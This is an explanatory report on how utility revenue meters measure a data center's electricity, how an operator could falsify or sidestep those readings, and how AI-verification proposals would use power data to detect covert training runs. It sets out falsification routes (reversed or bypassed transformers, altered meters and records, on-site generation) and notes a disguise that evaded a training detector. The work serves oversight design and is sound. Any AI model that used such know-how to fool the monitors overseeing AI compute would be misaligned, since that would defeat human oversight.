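# Integrity of utility revenue metering against tampering by a data-center customer

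## How a data center's electricity is measured for billing

A revenue meter is the meter a utility uses to bill a customer or to settle a wholesale market. A data center that buys power from the grid has at least one, usually at or near the delivery point, where the utility's network ends and the customer's begins. Training a large AI model takes a great deal of power, so a body that wanted to check on such training (the overseer) could start with the meter's record of the site's electrical load. But the company that runs the data center (the operator) is also the metered customer, and much of the metering equipment may stand on its land. Whether an overseer can rely on the readings depends on how hard it would be for the operator to falsify them, and on whether measurements from elsewhere on the grid would expose the attempt.

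A few electrical terms come first. Power, in watts, is a rate; energy is power multiplied by time, so a load of one megawatt (MW) running for an hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh). Grids carry bulk power as alternating current on three conductors, called phases, whose voltages rise and fall a third of a cycle apart. The voltage that names a line, such as 138 kilovolts (kV), is the voltage between any two of the conductors. Between one conductor and the ground it is smaller by a factor of √3, or about 79.7 kV. When current and voltage do not peak at the same moment, some of the current does no net work, and the power factor is the fraction of voltage times current that counts as real power. The total for the three phases is a sum:

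P = V₁I₁cos θ₁ + V₂I₂cos θ₂ + V₃I₃cos θ₃

Here V is each phase's voltage to ground, I its current, and cos θ its power factor. A meter for a large customer must compute this sum continuously from all three voltages and currents.

### From the conductor to the meter

Ordinary meters cannot take a data center's current and voltage directly. Oncor's *Why Do Some Meters Have a Multiplier Greater than 1?* explains that the Texas utility limits its meters to 320 amperes and 240 volts and uses instrument transformers above those limits. These devices scale current or voltage down by a known ratio. A current transformer (CT) carries the line current through its primary winding, often just the line conductor passing once through a ring, and produces a small proportional current in a secondary winding of many turns. *Metering 101* (Perry Lawton, 2024), a training course from the metering company TESCO,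 gives the example of a 1200:5 CT, which turns 1,200 amperes on the line into 5 amperes at the meter. A voltage transformer (VT) similarly reduces the line voltage to about 115 or 120 volts.

On a transmission line, the current and voltage transformers often share a housing. PG&E's *Electric Revenue High-Voltage Metering* (2024), a California utility's rulebook, requires these combined units for services from 34.5 kV through 230 kV. Secondary wires run from each unit to a junction box on the supporting structure, then through a dedicated conduit to the meter cabinet, at most 100 feet away.

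The limit on distance comes from burden, the electrical load that the wires, connections and meter place on the current transformer (CT). Too much burden makes a CT deliver less current than its ratio specifies. The wire between the CT and the meter is the most common source of excess burden, according to *Metering Application Requirements* (2024), a standard from the Bonneville Power Administration, a US federal agency that supplies power in the Northwest. Tom Lawton (2025), in *Introduction to Instrument Transformer Rated Metering*, another TESCO course, adds that CT errors always lower the reading, so the utility loses money.

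The wires run to a test switch in or near the cabinet. The switch lets a technician isolate the meter, calibrate it, or measure the live currents. Removing a household meter cuts off the house because the meter is part of the supply circuit. A meter behind instrument transformers is outside that circuit, and Tom Lawton points out that removing it leaves the customer's supply unaffected. A data center could therefore run at full load while its meter recorded nothing, and only the gap in the data would show it.

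The meter is a small computer that converts the scaled voltages and currents to digital form, multiplies them, adds up the phases and accumulates the result as energy. The Bonneville Power Administration requires its meters to record real and reactive energy in both directions (reactive energy is associated with the part of the current that does no net work) and to store at least 45 days of these records. For billing, the meter keeps one total for every five minutes. Such fixed-period totals are called interval data.

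### From the meter to the bill

The utility collects interval data remotely. Bonneville Power Administration's collection system calls each meter hourly or daily, retrieves the five-minute values, sets the clock in meters used only for billing, and checks for drift. Bonneville prefers to use its own cellular link. Its second choice is a connection through the customer's network or a public internet provider, and it notes that it then depends on that party to keep the connection working. BC Hydro's *Requirements for Complex Revenue Metering* (2016), which cover customers at transmission voltages including 138 kV, normally provide for a main meter and a backup meter, both read remotely.

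Validation comes next. Bonneville checks all its revenue data under a written policy and may compare them with readings that its control system gathers from substations every two seconds. Many unintentional errors can arise by this stage. *Settlement C Causes* (2015), a list from PJM, the grid operator for part of the eastern United States, includes meters that lose one phase, incorrectly programmed meters, bad estimates for missing data, and meters that somebody changed in the field but not in the settlement system.

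The bill may also be adjusted for losses, because a meter some distance from the delivery point, or on the far side of a power transformer, records a different amount of energy from the amount delivered. BC Hydro calculates the correction from the manufacturer's test report on the transformer and from line data that the customer supplies and a professional engineer certifies. Bonneville makes the correction in its billing database and leaves the meter's readings unchanged. The percentages are small, and Tom Lawton warns that a utility's normal checks for high or low readings would therefore miss a mistake in them. He adds that on large loads the billing adjustment can easily reach the million-dollar range.

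The utility calculates energy use by subtracting the previous meter reading from the current one and multiplying the difference by the meter multiplier, according to *Meter Multiplier*, a customer page from the Kentucky utilities LG&E and KU. With interval data, the utility instead adds up the energy used in each interval. Large customers typically pay for both the energy they use over the billing period and their demand, which is the rate at which they draw power at their peak.

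### A 200 MW load, step by step

Suppose a data center draws a steady 200 MW at 138 kV with a power factor of 0.98. The current in each conductor is

I = 200,000,000 ÷ (√3 × 138,000 × 0.98) ≈ 854 amperes.

A 1200:5 CT divides the current by 240, so about 3.6 amperes reach the meter. For the voltage, the example assumes a 700:1 VT, double the 350:1 ratio that Bonneville Power Administration lists for 69 kV lines. It reduces 79.7 kV to about 114 volts. From these inputs, the meter calculates roughly 1,190 watts, about the draw of a small electric heater.

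The utility multiplies the meter's reading by both ratios (240 × 700 = 168,000) to recover the true load, so each watt-hour the meter measures represents 168 kilowatt-hours on the line. The data center uses 16.7 MWh in five minutes, which the meter measures as 99 watt-hours.

The multiplication is exact, but it carries any mistake in the inputs or in the ratios straight through to the bill. Tom Lawton gives the usual consequences. With one CT of three reversed, its phase subtracts instead of adding, and the customer's bill falls to a third. A broken wire to one CT leaves two thirds. A CT ratio that somebody entered in the billing system at half its true value halves the bill. Applied to the example, with equal load on the three phases:

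| Condition | Load on the record |
|---|---|
| Everything correct | 200 MW |
| Meter reads 0.1 percent low | 199.8 MW |
| One CT wire broken | 133 MW |
| CT ratio entered as 600:5 | 100 MW |
| One CT reversed | 67 MW |

The second row shows a meter with the largest error that Bonneville's required accuracy class allows. A technician who tested only the meter would find nothing wrong in the three rows below it.

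Such errors do happen, and they can last for years. Toronto Hydro, the city's electricity distributor, paid $37.8 million for power it never used because of a wrong multiplier at one metering station, and nobody caught the mistake for nearly two years, according to Electricity Forum's *Toronto zapped by bad meter*. The companies involved disputed whose fault it was. The same sum appears in the Ontario Energy Board's *Final Order* (2005). Utility Dive reported that a wrong multiplier at a Mississippi high school led to a refund of $1.23 million plus interest. In Orlando, the municipal utility made $1.2 million in billing adjustments for businesses it had overcharged because of a wiring configuration, some of them for as long as 20 years, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Records show OUC paid back $1.2 million for electricity overcharges* (2024). In all three cases the customers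 were overcharged, so they had a strong reason to notice the error.

### Five types of falsification

False information about a data center's load can arise at any point along this chain or outside it. It can be divided into five types according to where it arises.

- *Load connected ahead of the meter.* Some equipment takes its power upstream of the instrument transformers. Everything in the chain works properly, but part of the load never passes through it. BC Hydro guards against the innocent version with a rule that a site's station service, the supply for the substation's own equipment, must branch off on the customer's side of the metering point.
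- *Altered sensing.* The instrument transformers or the secondary wiring give the meter a false copy of the current or voltage. The meter then measures the wrong quantity accurately.
- *An altered meter.* The inputs are right, but a change to the meter's hardware, program or clock makes the readings wrong.
- *Altered records.* The meter reads correctly and the numbers change afterwards, in transmission, in the database, through the multiplier, or in the copy that reaches the overseer.
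- *True readings that mislead.* Every number is correct and the reader still draws the wrong conclusion. On-site generation is the obvious case. Power made on the customer's side of the revenue meter never crosses it, so the meter truthfully shows a smaller load than the computers are using.

The boundaries between these types are not always clear. Changing a multiplier counts as altering records if it is stored in the billing system, but as altering the meter if it is stored in the meter's settings. The fifth type is "falsification" only in a loose sense, since the operator need not alter anything, but the result can be the same for an overseer.

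None of the types alone reveals intent, because honest faults occur at the same points. The Wisconsin Administrative Code requires utilities to count billing corrections separately for inaccurate meters, faulty installations, wrong multipliers, and fraud or theft. At Meta's data center in Clonee, Ireland, a record-keeping error meant that only seven percent of the energy use was recorded over 18 months. The network company had put new substations into service without registering their meters, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta begins paying underpaid Irish data center electricity bill*. Meta itself contacted the grid authority.

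### Two motives

Utilities and regulators have designed their defenses against people who steal electricity to lower their bills, and their remedies are financial. Under the Texas Administrative Code, for instance, a utility that finds a meter outside the accuracy standard corrects past readings within set limits, issues adjusted bills, and charges the customer for any tampering and repair.

If the operator in the example hid 20 MW, a tenth of its load, for a full year, the utility would not bill for 20 × 8,760 = 175,200 MWh. At an illustrative price of $60 per MWh, it would lose about $10.5 million, not counting any demand charge, out of an annual energy bill of about $105 million. A loss of that size gives the utility a strong reason to investigate, although Toronto Hydro lost considerably more and took nearly two years to discover the loss.

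An operator trying to conceal its activity instead wants a record that is lower than the truth, or merely different from it. It may not care about saving money, and may be willing to pay for concealment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated eight ways of disguising a training run from a power meter outside the operator's control, without tampering with the meter. Only one evaded the paper's detector, and in small-scale training it took 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result. If energy use rose in step, disguising a 20 MW run this way would cost an extra $10 million to $28 million a year in electricity. Whether an operator would pay that is uncertain and depends on what the training run is worth to it, but one that would pay it would not be deterred by a $10.5 million power bill.

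The utility's commercial reason to catch falsification depends on how much money it loses. An operator that under-records its load costs the utility money, whatever the operator's motive. Shifting recorded energy between intervals while keeping the total the same costs the utility little or nothing, unless the operator's price varies by the hour or its recorded peak changes. If the operator pays the correct bill but gives the overseer a doctored copy of the data, the utility loses nothing and has no commercial reason to investigate.

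## What AI verification studies require of a power meter

An overseer that cannot count on the utility to investigate must decide for itself what it needs from a data center's load data. Researchers in AI verification, who study how to check that a company or state follows agreed rules on AI, set three requirements for this data. The operator must not be able to forge it, the readings must be frequent enough to show what the overseer is looking for, and the data must cover the whole load, with no supply that bypasses the meter. How much each requirement matters depends on what the overseer wants to learn.

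### Power monitoring in proposed AI agreements

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and their verification. Five include monitoring power consumption to find undeclared data centers. Finding a site demands the least of a power meter, since a large AI data center draws a heavy, steady load.

Other proposals would use the readings to measure a site that the overseer already knows about. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest using a site's total energy use to estimate how many floating-point operations (FLOP) it performed. FLOP are the arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a training run. They warn that such coarse measurements might catch only large violations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*,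 describe "power accounting", in which the overseer calculates how much power the declared chips should draw and checks the actual draw for a surplus that undeclared chips might explain. They estimate that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 130 MW. At that rate, the 20 MW that the operator hid in the earlier example would run about 15,000 of them. Scher and Thiergart note that the comparison is harder at a site that mixes old chips with new ones or AI chips with other computers.

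*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, lists power measurements among the on-site checks its inspectorate could use, along with cameras, inspectors and controls built into the chips. According to the commentary, power, heat and network traffic at a site's perimeter would probably give only some clues about what is going on inside, but a combination of methods could provide reasonable assurance.

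These uses need a complete and untampered record, but not a fast one. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates power monitoring as ready now for coarse detection, because facilities already meter their power. That rating does not extend to telling AI training apart from other heavy computing. When Ansari wrote, in April 2026, no published study had measured how often a power-based detector would raise a false alarm. Six months later, Kimpson and colleagues reported false-alarm rates, though from simulated data centers.

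### Detecting a training run at the site's meter

The method looks for a regular cycle in power use. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time, then pause to exchange results. Power rises while they compute and falls while they exchange results, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests, has no such regular cycle in the simulation, because requests join and leave the queue all the time.

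The beat's frequency drifts because one slow or overheated chip delays all the others. To track it, the detector cuts a five-minute power trace into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second (hertz, Hz). It then searches for the strongest line of peaks whose frequency changes only slowly from frame to frame. If the line's score exceeds a threshold, the detector reports training. Kimpson and colleagues set that threshold so that 1 percent of traces without a dominant training run would exceed it.

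When the simulated operator did not try to hide, the detector caught every run whose beat drifted moderately and 96 percent of those with the largest drift tested. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent of steady runs, but only 59 percent once the beat drifted slightly. Longer observation helps when the operator does try to hide. The detector missed 73 percent of five-minute traces that used the most effective disguise in the study, but it caught 87 percent of such runs over a full day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per run.

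The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, or with averaging over a full second, the detector caught only about a third of runs. A meter that filters out fast variations before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the same range of rhythms.

The study assumes that the overseer installs and owns the meter, chooses its specification and can tell if anyone has tampered with it. The operator may know exactly how the detector works but cannot alter the readings. The detection rates therefore hold for a trusted meter, but they do not show how well the method would work on readings that the operator could influence.

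The simulation could not be checked against a real facility because companies keep whole-facility measurements private, and the inference part of the model is the study's own construction. Some honest loads, such as a large batch of identical inference jobs, may also have a training-like rhythm. An alarm therefore shows only that something periodic is running, and the overseer still has to find out what. Equipment that smooths the load before it reaches the meter can also weaken the signal, and operators may install it simply because the grid needs steadier demand.

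### Why billing data lose the signal

Interval data fall far short of this specification. Suppose the site's power follows a simple cycle around its average:

P(t) = P₀ + A sin(2πft)

Here P₀ is the average power, A is how far the power swings above and below it, and f is the number of cycles per second. When a meter averages over a window of T seconds, the high and low halves of each complete cycle cancel. Only a leftover piece of an incomplete cycle can contribute, and it is spread over the whole window. Averaging therefore multiplies the swing by

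|sin(πfT) / (πfT)|

The sine is at most 1, so the factor is at most 1/(πfT). For a cycle of about 1 Hz and a 15-minute interval, T is 900 seconds and the factor is at most 1/(900π), or about 0.00035. At exactly 1 Hz the factor is zero, because the interval contains exactly 900 cycles.

The example is again the 200 MW data center, with a load that swings 30 MW above and below its average once a second. The table gives the half-second value from the formula and the upper limit for each longer window.

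| Averaging window | Share of the swing that survives | Remaining swing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 64% | 19 MW |
| 1 minute | at most 0.53% | 160 kW |
| 5 minutes | at most 0.11% | 32 kW |
| 15 minutes | at most 0.035% | 11 kW |
| 60 minutes | at most 0.009% | 3 kW |

An 11 kW ripple on a 200 MW load would be hard to find because a warm afternoon or a busier hour changes the load by far more. The readings are also 15 minutes apart, so whatever remains of a one-second cycle looks like a slow drift, and no analysis of the interval data alone can recover the original cycle.

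The revenue meter loses the detail when it adds up its measurements into an interval total. A faster device connected to the same instrument transformers could in principle keep it, but if someone had altered those transformers or their wiring, both devices would receive the same false signal. Kimpson and colleagues envision a separate meter, for example one clamped around an input cable.

Sensors closer to the chips can do more. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports 97 percent accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work, using a probe that sampled the current of a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current from one such chip and trained a detector only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar.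 It caught all 188 test episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The overseer has to trust the reference recording as well as the probe, because with a corrupted reference the monitor could miss training and give no sign that it was failing.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a few standard electricity meters may be enough to measure a whole data center's power use, but that measuring every chip precisely might mean redesigning the servers and installing thousands of devices.

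### How much computation a perfect meter can rule out

Averaging power readings preserves total energy, so billing data might suit a method that converts energy into computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examined the limits of this conversion in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. They formally assume that the meter is trustworthy: nobody can forge the power trace, and the readings differ from the true power only by random noise, which they then set to zero. They also assume that the work the operator declared really ran, and ask how much additional work could have run unseen.

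The energy E that a machine uses over some period is

E = rC + E₀

where C is the number of operations, r is the average energy per operation and E₀ is the energy that goes into everything else, such as idle circuits and fans. The meter supplies only E. To get C, the overseer needs the other two, and neither is constant. On an Nvidia A100 chip, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly depending on the number format. Even within one common 16-bit format it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, so the same energy could pay for one amount of computation or for nearly twice as much.

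The result is the largest amount of hidden computation that the reading cannot exclude, divided by everything the machine could have computed in that time in its declared number format. In the worst case this ratio is 1.16. It can exceed 1 because the chip works faster in some formats than in the declared one. The worst case is an upper limit that assumes every uncertain quantity favors the operator at once, and a real chip may not be able to reach it. Still, in matched experiments, two runs used the same total energy although one did extra work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity.

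The limit falls to 0.34 if the overseer reruns the declared work on its own hardware and knows the clock speed at which the operator's chip ran. There is currently no deployable way to establish that speed, and without it the limit stays near 1. Assuming that any hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the realistic AI workloads in the study brings the limit to 0.071, and a tighter estimate of the overhead brings it to 0.059. All these figures come from individual chips of one model, measured with the chip's own energy counter. A meter on the site's supply would also measure cooling and conversion losses, which Kimpson and colleagues expect to widen the uncertainty.

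An operator that only wants to understate how much computing it has done may have little reason to tamper with the meter, because an accurate reading already leaves so much room for understatement. Tampering would help an operator more where the overseer uses the size of the load to count chips, or its pattern over time to identify training.

### What interval data can support

Provided they are genuine and complete, the revenue meter's ordinary records can still answer several questions.

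| Question | What interval data can show |
|---|---|
| How much energy did the site take from the grid? | The total for any billing period |
| How high did its load go? | The highest interval average, but not brief peaks within an interval |
| When did a large load start or stop? | The time, to within about one interval |
| Does the load fit the declared chips? | A rough check, if the overseer knows the chip types and the overhead |
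| How much computation ran? | A weak upper limit |
| Was the site training a model? | No reliable answer without a faster meter |

Dates may be the most useful of these. A new 20 MW hall adds about 1.7 MWh to every five-minute total once it starts up, and a later drop is just as visible. Scher and Thiergart propose using a fall in power draw as evidence that an operator has shut its chips down, as long as the overseer also knows what generators the site has.

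That condition again requires metering to cover all of the site's power. Even a better meter at the delivery point would miss on-site generation. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors may have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and suggest comparing the metered load with the site's cooling equipment, electrical equipment and heat output.

### Dependence on the utility

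The overseer must first obtain the billing records. Koopmanschap and Barten object that power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation, which limits its use against an unwilling state, whereas satellite monitoring needs no one's permission. They add that the size of a load does not show that it is used for AI. A utility will notice a steady 10 MW load, but smelters, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines can look much the same.

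The objection is strongest when the overseer is searching for secret sites. At a declared data center, an agreement could require the operator to release its utility data or accept a separate meter. But the utility may not be independent of the operator. If both answer to a government that wants to conceal a training run, the utility could help alter the records, and measurements from elsewhere on its grid might offer little protection.

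Baker and colleagues suggest protecting the overseer's own meters with a simple design that all parties have examined, a supply chain that the overseer trusts, enclosures that show whether they have been opened, and routine inspection of a random sample. Inspectors could read the logs on site under the owner's supervision, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear facilities. Ansari also takes the agency's practice as the model and argues that equipment for overseeing AI need not withstand every attack if it reliably reveals that one has taken place.

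## Rules on who owns, seals and reads the meter

The utility usually owns the meter, but that only partly addresses the risk of tampering. Somebody also has to supply the instrument transformers, mount them, house them, seal them, hold the meter's passwords and keep the communications link working. In each of the four systems compared below, the customer may own or supply at least part of the equipment. The rules are also only requirements, so a duty to fit a seal does not show that a technician fitted one.

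The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of the Texas grid. Its rules bind Oncor, the utility that serves the Dallas area and its many data centers. ERCOT's *Nodal Protocols* (2025) sets out these rules, and its *Settlement Metering Operating Guide* (2026) gives more detail for some meters. Other states, such as Virginia, have their own rules and utility tariffs, so the Texas arrangements may not apply there.

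In Great Britain, metering companies must follow the Retail Energy Code Company's *Consolidated Metering Code of Practice* (2025). Diagrams from npower Business Solutions, an electricity supplier, show who provides each piece of equipment. BC Hydro is the Canadian example. For India, the table follows the original text of the Central Electricity Authority's (2006) national regulations, which treat ordinary consumer meters differently from interface meters. Interface meters serve power companies and large customers that connect directly to the transmission grid and may buy from suppliers other than their local utility.

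| | Texas | Great Britain | British Columbia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter | Utility, or an owner the customer chooses | Meter operator provides it | BC Hydro | Utility; customer may buy a consumer meter |
| Instrument transformers | Utility, with exceptions at some power plants | Network company, or the landlord in some buildings | BC Hydro supplies, customer installs; generators supply their own | Count as part of the meter |
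| Structure and site | Varies | Customer's enclosure at some high-voltage sites | Customer provides the structure, sometimes in its own substation | Customer's premises or outside them |
| Seals | Utility, with ERCOT's numbered seals on some meters | Meter operator and network company | BC Hydro, under federal law | Utility; both parties on interface meters |
| Programming | Utility holds the password | – | BC Hydro | No on-site adjustment of interface meters, except the clock |
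| Reading | Utility or ERCOT | – | BC Hydro | Utility |
| Witnesses at tests | ERCOT or affected market participants | – | – | Supplier and buyer, for interface meters |

A dash marks a matter that other rules or contracts govern.

The Texas rules depend on who reads the meter. The utility reads ordinary customers' meters and sends the data to ERCOT. ERCOT polls (reads remotely) the meters of power plants, grid batteries and some two-way connections. A data center would normally have a utility-read meter, but would generally get an ERCOT-polled meter if its generators delivered 10 MW or more to the grid. A load of 10 MW or more that has registered to provide services to the grid may also ask for an ERCOT-polled meter. The operating guide, which contains detailed safeguards, covers only ERCOT-polled meters.

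### Customers that own or hire

Texas lets some electricity customers, potentially including data center operators, own the meters used to bill them. Under *Competitive Metering Services* (2007), a rule of the state's Public Utility Commission, a commercial or industrial customer of an investor-owned utility may choose who owns its meter: the customer itself, its electricity retailer, the utility, or anyone else the customer authorizes. The option dates from 2004, and ERCOT still provided for it in 2025, though not for polled meters.

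A customer who owns the meter has only limited control over it. The customer must ask the utility to install or remove it, and must choose a model from a list that ERCOT keeps. Only the utility may hold the password that can change billing settings, and nobody else may have the ability to alter the data collected for the utility's bill. The customer has a right to physically access the meter to collect its data, where that is technically feasible and does not compromise the data, so an employee of the operator may have a lawful reason to be at the meter. Of the five types of falsification, this arrangement gives the most opportunity for altering the meter, although the password and the seals make this harder.

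The rule applies only to the meter. The utility is still responsible for installing, controlling and maintaining the instrument transformers and wiring. In India, a consumer that buys its own meter has even less control over it. The utility tests, installs and seals the meter, and the Central Electricity Authority does not let the consumer claim it as an asset until the utility has permanently removed it from the utility's system.

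In Great Britain, a meter operator, which is a separate company from the one that owns the cables, provides the meter, its communications equipment and the wiring between the meter and the test terminals. The Retail Energy Code Company assumes that the supplier, the network company or the consumer has a contract with the meter operator. A data center can therefore be the paying client of the company that maintains its meter. This gives the data center no right to touch the equipment, but it creates a commercial relationship that an overseer would want to know about.

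The British safeguard is the accreditation of meter operators. An operator must join the code and gain approval before it can work, and a performance board can withdraw that approval. An operator has a strong reason not to falsify a meter for one client because losing approval would put it out of the metering business, but this deterrent works only if somebody discovers the falsification.

### Transformers, wiring and the building

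Customers often have a larger role with the instrument transformers than with the meter. At a site that only consumes power, BC Hydro supplies the transformers, but the customer builds the support structure, installs the transformers on it and connects their high-voltage side. BC Hydro then connects the low-current wires that run to the meter. For outdoor equipment, the customer also installs the cable and junction box, using BC Hydro's materials.

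The customer's contractors therefore do the work that determines which conductors pass through the transformers. This makes two types of falsification possible: connecting load ahead of the meter and altering the sensing. BC Hydro must approve the location of the metering equipment. Transformers installed indoors among the customer's switchgear must have their own compartment, with a permanent label, a lockable door and nothing inside except BC Hydro's metering equipment. The wires must run to the meter cabinet in a continuous conduit that is visible wherever possible.

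Interlocks prevent anyone from opening the compartment until the supply is visibly disconnected. They make tampering harder during operation, but they are meant to protect workers, and the customer installs them and secures the spare keys. An overseer should therefore not count them as a barrier against the operator.

A generator has more responsibility than an ordinary customer. It typically buys its own individual transformers, but Measurement Canada, the federal agency for trade measurement, must approve the model, and BC Hydro must approve the choice before the purchase. A data center that sold power from its own plant might come under these terms, depending on its contract. The approval covers the model and its specifications, so it does not by itself show that the installed transformer still has the ratio on its nameplate.

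In Britain, who provides the metering equipment depends on the type of connection. The network company usually provides the current transformers, the test terminals and the panel that holds the meter. In some large buildings, however, the landlord runs a private network and, according to npower Business Solutions, provides the current transformers, voltage connections and panel. If a data center's operator were also the landlord, or belonged to the same corporate group, it would own everything the meter depends on for its signal. For high-voltage supplies, one diagram shows the network company's switchgear feeding a customer-owned transformer, with the meter panel in the customer's metering enclosure.

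ERCOT's written protocols give Texas utilities the most complete control of the four systems, but they still allow power plants to own part of the polled metering equipment. The owner must then maintain and repair that part, which is another way sensing could be altered. This would matter for a data center that shared a connection with a power plant.

For polled meters, the utility must document the transformers by sending ERCOT a drawing of the metering circuit, the manufacturer's test certificate or an engineer's certification, and readable photographs of each new nameplate. If the transformers can't be photographed because they are inside other equipment, a licensed engineer certifies what is there. Some sites have current transformers on only two of the three phases, which gives accurate readings only if the equipment behind the meter is connected in certain ways. An engineer must certify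 that configuration too, and on some distribution systems the plant's owner must provide the certificate.

ERCOT requires the utility to test a polled meter every year but does not require periodic tests of conventional magnetic instrument transformers after installation. The utility does check the burden on the current transformers each year and the condition of the secondary wiring at least every three years. In India, the Central Electricity Authority requires a test of consumer meters above 650 volts only once every five years. That test should cover the entire metering system, including the transformers, but a change could go unnoticed for longer unless something else prompted a test.

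### Passwords and event logs

Someone with the programming password can alter a modern meter without opening it, so the password matters as much as the cover. In Texas the utility keeps the programming password of a polled meter and may not give it to any market participant (a company registered to take part in the ERCOT market). The owner of a metered plant may ask for a read-only password. ERCOT receives enough access to correct the meter's clock.

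ERCOT requires at least two meter passwords, one of them read-only, each with at least four letters or digits. That minimum is short by present standards, though utilities may use longer passwords. In British Columbia, a generator leases its main meter from BC Hydro, which programs, tests, seals and periodically reverifies it under the federal Electricity and Gas Inspection Act. At sites that only consume power, BC Hydro supplies and installs the meters.

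The Texas rules also require a polled meter to log when someone reprograms it, changes its clock or puts it into test mode, which suspends normal recording. The meter must log a loss of power or a large voltage drop on any phase as well. ERCOT collects these events along with the readings. When the utility programs the meter, ERCOT also receives a file of the meter's settings, so it could compare later settings with the approved ones.

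The operating guide's required events do not include a lost or reversed current, although a manufacturer may well include an alarm for it. In the 200 MW example, either fault removed a third or more of the load from the record. The Central Electricity Authority requires Indian consumer meters with voltage transformers to record missing voltage. Regulators there may also require a log of reversed, shorted or open current circuits and of abnormal magnetic fields. An overseer would need those optional features to protect against altered sensing.

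An overseer who wants to know when a load ran needs an accurate meter clock. ERCOT allows the clocks on meters it polls to be off by 1 percent of the settlement interval, or nine seconds in 15 minutes. For utility-read meters, the tolerance is 5 percent, or 45 seconds. Both are small compared with the interval, so a clock error within these limits could not hide the start of a large load.

### Who controls the data

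For a utility-read meter, ERCOT relies on the utility to validate the readings, fill any gaps and submit the result, and does not validate the data again. The data-center operator has no part in this process, so the rules give it little opportunity to alter the records there, assuming the utility does not cooperate with it.

A polled meter offers better protection because ERCOT takes the raw readings directly from it. The utility may also read the meter with its own system. Comparing the two organizations' records would then reveal a false entry in one of them.

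Readings could also be altered between the meter and the overseer. Under *Competitive Metering Services*, the customer owns its meter data and decides who else may have access, whoever owns the meter. An overseer would therefore need the operator's permission or a legal power to obtain the data. With either, it could request the readings directly from the utility instead of relying on a copy from the operator. This would remove one of the easiest ways to alter the records, at almost no cost. The operator could still withdraw its permission, so an agreement would have to forbid that.

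The communications link gives the customer a smaller opportunity to tamper. At a site with a wired telephone connection, BC Hydro requires the customer to supply the line. The customer also provides the circuit that powers the meter cabinet. By controlling either one, the customer could interrupt the remote readings, deliberately or through poor maintenance. Whether the customer could also change the readings depends on how well the meter and the utility protect the data in transit.

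Texas polled meters store at least 45 days of interval data, so the utility can collect the data later if communications are interrupted. The utility must restore a polled metering point within 12 hours if there is no working backup meter, and within five business days if there is one. Indian interface meters need to store only ten days of data, so a long communications failure could leave a permanent gap unless someone collected the data on site.

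### When the customer supplies the reading

Texas has one arrangement in which a company's own sensors feed a meter used for settlement. A grid battery uses some electricity to charge and some for auxiliary equipment such as cooling. The market bills these two uses differently, but the battery's design may make separate metering impractical. In that case, the owner may calculate the auxiliary load from its internal sensors and send the result to the utility's meter at least every four seconds.

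ERCOT must approve the method used to calculate the auxiliary load. Each year a company officer attests to the figures, and an independent Texas engineer audits them to confirm that they do not understate the load. The audit must consider how the sensors' accuracy declines with age. If the owner cannot produce both the attestation and the audit, it must rebuild the metering or lose the favorable price for its charging energy.

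The owner's sensors replace instrument transformers for part of the load, so tampering with those sensors could falsify the readings. The possible gain is limited because the utility still measures the total energy entering the battery. A false figure would only move energy between price categories. A similar rule could suit an overseer that lets a data center report the split between computing and cooling while a separate meter measures the whole site.

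On-site generation remains a problem under all of these arrangements. An amendment that was awaiting implementation in April 2025 would have required a separate polled meter for some large loads that share a generator's grid connection. It applied only to loads that had registered to let the grid operator control their demand, so it would not have covered every data center beside a power plant. Where it did not apply, accurate meter readings could still be misleading about how much power the data center used.

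### What seals are for

A seal is weak by design because it is meant to show that a cabinet has been opened, not to keep anyone out. This works only if the utility has sealed every useful point of entry, recorded the identity of each seal, and sent someone to check the seals. Tests and inspections are needed to establish how well seals perform in practice.

In India, the utility must seal the meter cover, terminal cover, test block and cabinet, where the site has them. The original regulations do not list the instrument transformers' enclosures as sealing points, although they count the transformers as part of the meter. ERCOT's rule for polled meters is broader and requires the utility to seal, as far as practicable, the metering equipment and any secondary device that could affect its performance.

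The British list is more specific and varies with voltage. For a low-voltage supply with current transformers, the Retail Energy Code Company requires a "specified seal" on the transformer chamber, the transformer's terminal cover, the test block and the metering panel. The technician crimps the seal with pliers that stamp an identifying mark. On high-voltage equipment, the boxes where the transformers' wires come together need only an "indicative seal", which is exempt from the rules on personal marks. These are minimums, and a company may use better seals. But a large data center would probably have a high-voltage supply, so the minimum is lower at some of the points that matter most for altered sensing.

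Texas and India trace seals differently. ERCOT issues uniquely numbered seals to Texas utilities for polled meters and their test switches. Indian manufacturers must provide software that tracks each new seal from production through storage, installation and inspection to disposal. These seals carry the utility's name or logo, and new meters must not use the older lead seals.

Great Britain controls the sealing pliers as well as the seals. Each technician has a set of dies, the parts of the pliers that stamp the mark. The employer must record who holds each set, keep no duplicates, report a missing set immediately, and keep records of lost or destroyed dies for at least ten years. These controls address the risk, common to all seals, that someone with a genuine replacement could open the equipment and reseal it without leaving an obvious sign.

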